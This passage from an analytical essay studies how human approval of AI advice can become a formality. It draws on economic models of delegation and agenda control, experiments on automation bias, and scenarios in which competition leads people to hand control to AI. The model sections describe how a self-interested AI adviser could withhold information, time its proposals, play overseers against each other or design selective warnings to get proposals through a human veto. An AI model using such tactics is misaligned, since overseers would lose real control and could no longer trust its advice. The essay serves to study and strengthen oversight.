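An adviser that decides 94 per cent of cases may still choose what the human would have wanted in many of them. Aghion and Tirole use α, a number between zero and one, to measure how well the subordinate's favourite project serves the boss. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same project. In (1 − E)e(1 − α) of cases, the outcome then differs from what a knowledgeable human would have chosen. In the right-hand column this comes to 47 per cent if α is 0.5, 9 per cent if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. A human whose goals match the adviser's perfectly is better off in the right-hand column, because the right project goes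 ahead in 99 per cent of cases, against 95 per cent in the left-hand column.

The adviser's real authority can be harmless when its goals match the human's, but the adviser still holds it. If the human changed her mind, like the vegetarian who starts wanting meat while her system keeps the slaughterhouses closed, their goals would match less closely (α would fall), and the adviser would still get its way on nearly all decisions.

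E and e can change, so the model can describe drift. Investigating takes effort, and the boss keeps doing it only while the benefit justifies the effort. Knowing the payoffs is worth (1 − αe)B to her, where B is the value of her favourite project. If α is 0.9, this is 0.55B when the adviser knows the answer half the time, but only 0.11B when the adviser knows it 99 per cent of the time. A sensible human with a mostly loyal adviser will therefore check less as the adviser improves, and her share of the decisions will shrink, even if she isn't lazy and the adviser doesn't deceive her.

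Her ability to check may also shrink. The committee in *AI 2027* reviews proposals but no longer writes any. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post about what humans would do after handing over power, argues that reviewing other people's solutions does not exercise the ability to produce them. The commenter expects the reviews to keep sounding competent long after that ability is gone.

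The subordinate might make checking easier, for example by telling the boss which projects deserve a look. Aghion and Tirole work out when he would want to. Let β be the share of his best possible payoff that he can expect when the boss chooses, and e the probability that he knows the answer himself. He gains from a better-informed boss only if β is greater than e. An adviser that knows the answer 99 per cent of the time would therefore want the human to know more only if her choices gave it over 99 per cent of the payoff it would get from its own choices. A subordinate with the formal right to decide loses nothing when the boss knows more, and in the basic model he always gains. A human who keeps the final word can thus make an adviser with different goals less forthcoming. This applies to an AI system only if it has goals of its own and acts on them strategically.

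Time pressure also gives the subordinate more authority. In a version of the model where the boss loses income while she investigates, she investigates less when the project has a short useful life, and if α is high enough she approves it at once. A subordinate might therefore hold back a project the boss would dislike until little time is left, although she may learn to distrust late proposals.

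Adding more humans doesn't reliably improve oversight. If nine council members have the same interests and each gets a ninth of the benefit from a better law, each has a reason to leave reading the drafts to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that, under ordinary assumptions about how much effort checking takes, adding overseers reduces oversight. Adding them can increase oversight if everyone can do a little checking with almost no effort. Members who disagree have better reason to read the drafts, but the adviser may also be able to play them off against each other.

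The claim that an ignorant boss always approves assumes that she would rather have the subordinate's favourite project than nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the workable projects would lose her money. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can use her formal authority to withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules out the harmful project, though she still can't tell which of the others is best. If she has only his word, she must weigh the risk of approving against what she might lose by doing nothing.

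### From bosses to AI systems

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to companies that use commercial language models for advice. Park argues that a model that proposes the options and describes their trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers approve every decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about research, where whoever selects the hypotheses and evidence that reach the decision-maker can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

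But the authority may lie with the company that sells the AI, which trains it to follow the company's own standards of safety and honesty. A customer can change the prompt but not the training. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the customer hands judgement to a system whose limits the seller has set. To test how tight those limits are, Park gave models 20 scenarios with two options each and checked whether they switched options when the circumstances changed. Park could compare versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training, and the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it good reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid, or more so.

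When managers follow such a system's advice, the people who trained it therefore hold part of the real authority. Shariff (2026) argues similarly in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that office politics continues when AI agents are introduced, but the leverage moves to whoever controls the agents' goals and permissions. This arrangement would be rule by a few humans through an AI, unless training had given the system goals that nobody chose.

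Other papers examine how much authority an organisation should give an AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats this authority as an amount to raise or lower as evidence about the system comes in. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that being willing to delegate every possible decision to a system requires total trust in its beliefs if its values match the human's, and close to perfect alignment if they may not. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the human approves nearly everything from an adviser whose α may be well below 1, because she compares each proposal only with doing nothing.

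*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) extends the 1997 model to pairs of workers and AI systems, but it links formal authority to the AI's superior information and real authority to the worker's judgement of the context. This nearly reverses the original, in which information gives a subordinate real authority. But a nurse who knows something about a patient that the software doesn't also has information, so her E is well above zero in that case.

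*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can let either a worker or an AI decide. The AI's choices fit the employer's wishes better, but the worker will not make the effort to learn about the options without some chance of deciding. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to leave the decision to the worker, and will spend less on making the AI reliable. It may therefore be hard to have both better advice and attentive humans.

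### A veto and its fallback

Even a fully informed human can lose most of the power a veto seems to give. In the model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), one party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to voters who know exactly what they are voting on. If they reject it, a fallback that neither side controls takes effect. The proposer has agenda control, power over which options reach the people who decide.

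Suppose policies lie on a line. The human's ideal is 0, the AI's is 8, and each wants an outcome as close as possible to its own ideal. Only the AI can make proposals. The human accepts any proposal at least as close to 0 as the fallback.

| Fallback | Proposals the human would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 to 10 | 8 |
| 6 | −6 to 6 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 2 |
| −6 | −6 to 6 | 6 |

With a fallback of 10, the AI gets its ideal policy. With a fallback of 2, the most it can get is 2, so it gains nothing by proposing a change. In the last row, the policy moves 12 points, past the human's ideal, and leaves her no better off than if she had refused. In each row, the veto guarantees only that the human will do no worse than the fallback, so how well it protects her depends on how good the fallback is for her.

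Romer and Rosenthal had school boards in mind. In Oregon, a school district needed voters' approval each year to spend more than a legal maximum, which was based on a 1916 figure increased by 6 per cent a year. In many districts the maximum was zero, so voters who rejected the budget would have left the schools with no such money. The model predicts that these districts would have larger budgets than districts with a generous maximum, other things being equal. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing to test this prediction when they published. They also concluded that most voters could be better off if the board were free to raise some tax without asking them, because the schools could then stay open after a "no" vote and the board could no longer threaten voters with closure.

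A council's fallback is whatever it can do without the AI system it relies on. If the council has its own drafting office, it can reject a bill and write another, which may put the fallback at 2. If it closes the office to save money, rejecting a bill means having no law, and the fallback may move to 10. The council still has its veto, but the AI system can now obtain an outcome of 8, whether or not it wanted the office closed.

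The model covers a single vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make repeated proposals, each of which becomes the new fallback if accepted. They prove that she then gets her favourite outcome whatever the first fallback is, even though the voters foresee her strategy and she cannot make binding promises. The proof requires enough different policies to choose from, as when a legislature divides money.

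An example with shortsighted voters, who accept any immediate gain, shows why a group is vulnerable. Suppose three council members have 30 coins each and the proposer has 10. She proposes 31 each for Anna and Ben and none for Carla, which leaves 38 for herself, and Anna and Ben vote for it. Next she offers Anna 32, Carla 1 and Ben nothing, and it passes because Anna and Carla both gain. A third proposal gives Carla 2, Ben 1 and Anna nothing. It also passes, leaving the proposer with 97 of the 100 coins. Ali and colleagues' voters are cleverer but still lose. A lone human with a veto could keep refusing, so in this respect a divided council is weaker than one person.

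### What the human believes about refusing

So far the human has known the fallback, but an AI adviser may also be her main source of information about it. Suppose the fallback is really 2, but the adviser has convinced her that it is 10. She will gladly accept 8, though refusing would have left her six points better off.

The adviser can change the outcome even if the human only partly believes it. If she thinks fallbacks of 2 and 10 are equally likely, she expects a refusal to leave her 6 points from her ideal on average, so she will accept a proposal of 6. She will accept 8 once she is at least 75 per cent sure that the fallback is 10. In this example of the epistemic handoff, the human still makes the choice, but each percentage point of belief that the adviser adds raises the highest proposal she will accept, which benefits the adviser.

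A careful human would ask why the adviser was making this proposal. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to a case where only the proposer knows the fallback, meaning what happens if the voters refuse. Each proposal then gives the voters a clue about the fallback. Banks (1993), in *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model*, also assumes that the proposer doesn't know exactly what the voters want. The proposer then asks for less than if the voters knew the fallback, and they are more likely to accept. One explanation is that asking for less makes a warning about refusal more believable, because a proposer who fears a refusal has reason to ask for less. So the human's ignorance about the fallback doesn't always favour the adviser, provided the human knows that the adviser has interests and takes them into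 account.

Reasoning well has limits too. Park cites a result by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow about someone who designs the tests or reports that another person will rely on. To apply it here, suppose the adviser can propose only 8, and the human thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the fallback is 10 and a 70 per cent chance that it is 2. Without more information, she refuses. The adviser then sets up a warning system that always sounds when the fallback is 10 and sounds one time in seven when it is 2. The human knows exactly how it works. When it sounds, she correctly concludes that there is a 75 per cent chance that the fallback is 10, and she accepts.

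The adviser gives the warning in 40 per cent of cases, so a proposal that would otherwise never pass now passes 40 per cent of the time, without the adviser ever lying. On average she ends up 4.4 points from her ideal, the same as if she had ignored the warnings and always refused, so the adviser gets all the benefit of the information. A human who wrongly believed there were no false alarms would do just as well here, but only because the adviser kept them rare. If the adviser gave such a human the warning every time, she would accept 8 every time, which is far worse for her than refusing.

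### Rivals and the cost of checking

Rosenthal (2012) grants in *The Setter Model* that the model he developed with Romer puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The model has one proposer who knows what the voters want, a fallback outside anyone's control, and a single vote. Aghion and Tirole's model also simplifies by having each party learn either everything or nothing. Multiplying (1 − E) by e is correct only if the human and the adviser succeed or fail independently. If the adviser did well mainly on questions that the human could answer anyway, it would decide fewer cases than the formula predicts.

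A second proposer can change the result completely. If another adviser, with an ideal of −8, may make counterproposals, it can answer the first adviser's offer of 8 with −7. The first then offers 6, and the bidding continues until one of them offers 0, which no other offer can beat. Two parties competing for votes behave in the same way. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether the proposer would keep some power under weaker competition. Two advisers that both favour 8 would have no reason to outbid each other, so whether AI systems can check other AI systems depends partly on whether they share goals.

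Rivals can also make the human better informed. Park draws on work by Dewatripont and Tirole in which advocates for opposite sides each select the evidence that suits them, as lawyers do, but the loser can appeal. In a referendum, voters can judge a proposal by whether someone whose interests they know endorses or opposes it. Lupia (1992) models such endorsements when voters are unsure what the proposer wants, and also considers proposals that are expensive to put on the ballot. Voters can learn from the expense because a proposer is unlikely to pay it for a trivial change.

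Without a rival adviser, the human has to check the advice herself. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts her approval as substantive only if she can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI are not enough, since they have not reliably improved joint decisions. Experiments on how people behave when they approve AI decisions only partly support this. Fluent advice can even make checking harder. According to *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), assistants that agree too readily build in unstated assumptions that experts then have to find, and in the most important decisions the results arrive too late to correct anyone's judgment.

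The burden of checking affects the outcome even when nobody checks. If the adviser proposes 8, the human who is 75 per cent sure that the fallback is 10, when it is really 2, sees a 25 per cent chance of saving 6 points by checking, so checking is worth 1.5 points to her. If the burden is greater than that, she approves without checking. If it is 1 point, she would check a proposal of 8 and reject it, so the best the adviser can do is propose 6, which is just low enough that she has no reason to check. If it is a quarter of a point, the adviser could get no more than 3. These figures assume that she infers nothing from the proposal itself. A human who reasoned like the voters in Banks's models would also wonder why the adviser proposed 3 when, if its warnings were true, it could have got 8.

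## What experiments show about people who approve AI decisions

If human approval of AI decisions is a formality, people should approve wrong decisions about as readily as right ones. Experimenters can test this because, unlike a council reviewing hundreds of draft laws, they know which decisions are wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount whatever contradicts it. Research on it is older than language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation, automated systems led people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the systems had failed to flag.

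### Catching wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating, presented as the output of a new AI product but actually simulated by the experimenters. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

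These radiologists had advice in both conditions, so the figures don't show how well they would have done alone. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did measure how accurate they were alone. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on what such models can do and how to evaluate their output. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group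 a doctor belonged to gave the first group 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent.

The first group also put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5 per cent of cases, against 76.1 per cent for the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was larger than the overall figures show. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases without errors, they got about 62 per cent of the other three right. The errors often misled them, but their approval was far from automatic. Some may have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT, since only about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

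Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with a similar design, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light averaged the judgements of three other language models, so the doctors still relied partly on AI in deciding when to doubt AI. That should work as long as the models don't all make the same mistakes.

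The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, as the models of advice predict, and when they already had a favourable view of AI.

It isn't clear that automation is the cause. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. People may find it hard to disagree with a confident adviser of any kind. If so, a king with a human Vizier would have the same trouble, although a single AI system can give the same wrong advice to thousands of officials at once.

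Many of the experiments that found automation bias used people with little reason to resist it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine paid online workers to do things they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing faster. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. In the studies that tested such experts and did find the bias, it was much weaker.

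In one trial in working clinics, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely do better than chance at telling these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no chatbot. This is evidence that the specialists did not copy the chatbot's assessment, because copying should have made their notes different. However, the notes would also look alike if the specialists had ignored the chatbot altogether.

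### Ignoring good advice

Judges' work is closer to governing than doctors' work is, and some American judges have used algorithms for years. The Public Safety Assessment scores defendants on nine factors to estimate whether they will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates, in both directions, did not differ significantly from those in cases without a recommendation.

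A judge who would have released the defendant anyway still counts as following a recommendation to release, so 70 per cent agreement with an algorithm doesn't mean that the algorithm decided 70 per cent of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with the algorithm from responding to it in a formal model, where the chance that a judge agrees is at least as high as the chance that the judge responds.

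Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in this literature that judges rely too much on algorithms. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, which found that the algorithm's recommendations lost influence over time. The drift reading of the convergence claim predicts the opposite.

But these algorithms are weak advisers. When one defendant will reoffend and another won't, the common pretrial tools rank the first as riskier between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One analysis of the field trial found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges were. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, e was low, so the share of cases that the adviser decides, (1 − E)e, had to be small. Judges who overrule a crude score might behave differently with an adviser that was nearly always right.

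Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm. Some did better than the algorithm by overruling it, apparently because they made good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct.

People also ignore strong AI advisers. The radiologist Pranav Rajpurkar's team gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to read. By one standard measure, the AI system outperformed 78 per cent of them, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The radiologists gave its output too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. He proposes letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high while doctors handle the rest. That might improve accuracy, but it would do so by ending human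 approval for the high-confidence cases. Experts may be especially prone to neglect. The medical reference service epocrates reports that aversion to algorithms appears in 75 per cent of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise.

### Whether a human and an AI beat the better of the two

Catching the AI's errors is only worthwhile if the human doesn't introduce more errors by rejecting good advice. To find the net effect, researchers compare the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They call it synergy when the two together do better than either alone.

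*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) did the same for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding, reading and coding the papers. The three humans checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so the project is itself a small example of joint work with limited human review. The table gives performance differences in standard deviations.

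| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for that comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effect sizes behind that comparison | 370 | 171 |

AI helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The intervals overlap and the studies covered different tasks, so the larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that teamwork is getting worse. Without the outlying experiments, the 2026 loss shrinks to −0.20. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

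The result depends most on whether the human or the AI is better at the task alone. In the 2024 analysis, pairs outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 69 per cent. In classifying bird photographs, people were 81 per cent accurate alone, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 90 per cent. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

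This loss is evidence that approval is more than a formality. Humans had the final say in over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis. If they had approved everything, each pair would have scored exactly as well as its AI. The pairs scored lower because people overruled the AI, often wrongly. An organisation that sees such results has a reason to remove the human veto, and competition may add to the pressure, so people could lose the veto partly because they use it.

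Recent trials with doctors show that much depends on how the doctors and the AI work together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

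Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The doctor and the model each analysed a case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both analyses. The 70 doctors averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they answered before the model and 85 per cent when they answered after it. The model alone averaged 87 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the pairs. The better procedure thus removed most of the loss by bringing the doctors up to the model's level, but there was no sign that they added anything to it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that doctors with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

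Pairs might do better if people could learn when to trust their partner. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and finds that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Pairs tended to show synergy when participants got this feedback along with the AI's explanations, and losses when they got explanations without feedback. The reanalysis only compares existing studies, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. If pairs do need feedback, a council is at a disadvantage, because it may wait ten years to learn whether a pension law worked and may never learn what the rejected draft would have done.

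Chess was an early test of humans and computers making decisions together. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov describes a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with computers and a powerful chess machine playing alone. Kasparov credited their skill at managing the machines. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human, and at the top of correspondence chess, where players may use them, nearly every game ends in a draw. The players may still contribute something, but it seldom decides a game.

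### What a human may add besides accuracy

Winning at chess is clearly defined, and experiments on advice also need questions with correct answers, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a defendant reoffends. Many government decisions have no agreed correct answer. If a council rejects an efficient tax because its citizens think it unfair, it has not made an error that a study of accuracy could detect.

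Experiments with AI judges show how the standard used to grade decisions can determine the result. *Judge AI* (2026) had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to professional judges and to law students. The researchers varied how strongly precedent favoured one side and how sympathetic the defendant was. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the human judges were influenced by factors outside the law, while the students and GPT-4o mostly followed precedent. Other leading models behaved like GPT-4o. Whether GPT-4o did better than the professionals depends on whether judges should apply the law as it stands or soften it when it would be cruel, which more data on how the model decides can't settle.

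Even the bail studies measure only part of a judge's job. A judge may also want to deter others or punish the offender, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that these aims can affect a decision independently of any prediction. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a similar objection in medicine. A commentary in the medical journal JAMA argued that AI could deliver better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors used AI, and the head of the American Medical Association replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

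*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says that humans should keep the power to set AI systems' goals and the power to reject or change their output on crucial matters. Neither power requires the human to forecast better than the AI. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation even if she knows less about surgery than the surgeon, because it is her body.

A veto can also be worth having when it lowers accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology and bail, rare errors may be extremely harmful. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, one of which would be a disaster causing 100 units of harm. A human reviewer blocks it, but also blocks 20 good decisions, causing 1 unit of harm each time. She has made the system 1.9 percentage points less accurate, so the results of a study that counted every error equally would favour removing her, yet she has prevented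 80 units of harm overall. If she always blocked 20 good decisions, her review would reduce expected harm as long as her chance of catching the disaster was above 20 per cent.

This defence of the veto works only if the reviewer notices when a decision threatens something she values, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this is hard. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, doubt that someone watching a busy system can do it, because attention drifts and odd results come to seem normal. For AI systems that take many small actions by themselves, they propose that humans write down rules, values and conditions for calling in a human beforehand, then inspect the results and revise. They also ask, as one might of the king and his Vizier, whether the system would have acted differently if the human's reasons had been different. The number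 of errors a human corrects doesn't answer that question, since she could correct none and still pass the test, or correct hundreds while the system pursued goals she had no part in choosing.

A human approver who lacks real control over a decision may serve mainly to take the blame. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that organisations may hold people responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

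### When the AI changes the human's mind

A human who is there to represent her own values, or her voters', has less to contribute if the AI supplies those values too. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested something close to this. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. People with this assistant argued for its side more often, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved the same way, even though the assistant had only suggested text. For a council whose laws an AI system drafts, this kind of influence is more worrying than open argument, because members would at least recognise an argument.

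AI can also change people's minds by arguing openly. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it well made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The techniques worked largely by getting models to make more factual claims, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate.

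Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk with a model that argued for one of the candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), they report that the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In later experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about ten points.

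Shifting a person's confidence by a few percentage points may or may not change whether she vetoes a proposal. If she accepts a proposal once she is 75 per cent sure that refusing would be a disaster, an adviser who raises her confidence from 72 to 76 per cent changes the outcome, but one who raises it from 40 to 44 per cent does not. An official talks to an adviser every day rather than once, but the effects may not add up, since people may grow wary or may already have heard all the arguments. In all of these experiments, the researchers had set the models up to take a side. An adviser without that aim might have less effect, or might push everyone in whatever direction its training favoured.

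AI can also change people's minds for the better. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A ruler whose adviser talks her out of a false theory is in a better position to rule. But it is hard to tell this kind of influence from the harmful kind while it is happening. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have noticed its influence but couldn't tell whether it had helped them.

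People also influence the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that when the model saw a doctor's answers first, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. If a model repeats its user's views, the decision still reflects those views, but a user who mistakes the repetition for a second opinion will be more confident than she should be.

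### From the laboratory to government

Few of these experiments involved anyone who governs. The closest is Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, ordinary citizens followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, but the civil servants in the third did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more careful, so officials' vigilance may depend on how recently something went wrong.

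Civil servants, the opposition or the courts might catch an error that a minister missed, a protection that a doctor working alone on six written cases lacks. Officials also have more reason to check than an online worker does, because their decisions have real consequences. But civil servants, opposition politicians and judges may be consulting the same AI system as the minister, and a minister may have far less time per decision than the doctors in these trials, who had roughly ten minutes per case.

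Field trials may also underestimate how much people will defer to a system once it is used in every case. In the trial with judges, recommendations appeared in only some cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* considers the possibility that judges respond more to an algorithm the more often they encounter it. If so, a trial that shows recommendations in half the cases would understate their influence when they appear in all of them. Most experiments are also too short to show whether people lose the skills they need to check the AI's decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how collaboration affects learning or skill retention.

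The rate of errors differs too. Experimenters plant many errors (12 in 40 for the radiologists and three in six for the doctors in Pakistan) so that they have something to measure, and participants who see that many may well become suspicious. If an AI adviser to a government made one serious error in 500 recommendations, an official who approved ten a week would see one about once a year. By then, after hundreds of sound recommendations, the official would have come to think that checking was a waste of time.

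## How competition and dependence shrink the human share of power

An official's superiors can insist on checks that the official thinks are pointless, but they are less likely to do so if a rival organisation has stopped checking and is doing better as a result. This pressure is central to the drift reading of the convergence claim, in which joint rule gradually becomes AI rule. Another argument for drift is that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people, and AI could end that need.

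### The price of waiting for a human

Suppose a ministry needs 100 hours to produce a regulation, including 5 hours for the minister's review. Dropping the review would save 5 per cent of the time. If AI made the other 95 hours of work ten times faster, the regulation would take 14.5 hours, and dropping the review would save 34 per cent. If AI made that work a hundred times faster, dropping the review would save 84 per cent. The review becomes a bigger obstacle as AI improves, even though the minister works as quickly as before.

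How much this matters depends on whether the ministry has a rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that cede control to AI systems to outperform those that keep strict human oversight, perhaps until the latter can no longer compete. States face similar pressure from other states, above all in defence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a military version, one of several scenarios in which nearly everyone dies. At first, human operators command drones remotely. Once fleets of tens of millions of drones have to coordinate, the armed forces leave almost all control to AI systems, and politicians only set the "red lines" that trigger an attack. When the automated attacks start to escalate, a leader who tries to stop them looks weak to voters.

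Elections can also reward politicians for giving up control to AI. In another of these scenarios, politicians all but promise to rubber-stamp whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves by most measures. A candidate who insisted on using her own judgement would have to explain why voters should accept worse results.

The human share of power may start to fall while humans are still involved in the work. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the humans on the winning teams mostly pass on what their assistants produce, much important work could come to reflect the assistants' values even though it carries a person's name.

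An organisation under this pressure can sensibly limit human approval to the decisions that matter most, and then keep raising the threshold. A ministry might review every contract at first, then only those above €1 million, and later only those above €10 million. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, calls an arrangement a "Centaur" if a human frames the problem and directs the work with an AI's help. In a "Minotaur", the AI drives the work while humans handle exceptions or hold a formal override. Jadad thinks an organisation can slide from Centaur to Minotaur without anyone deciding to, while its committees and signatures stay the same. In this account, the pursuit of profit speeds up the slide and accountability to voters slows it. Where legal liability is high, a human signature may hide a process that the AI leads. Jadad offers no measurements, however,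 and lists the effect of cost pressure on the slide among the questions that still need study.

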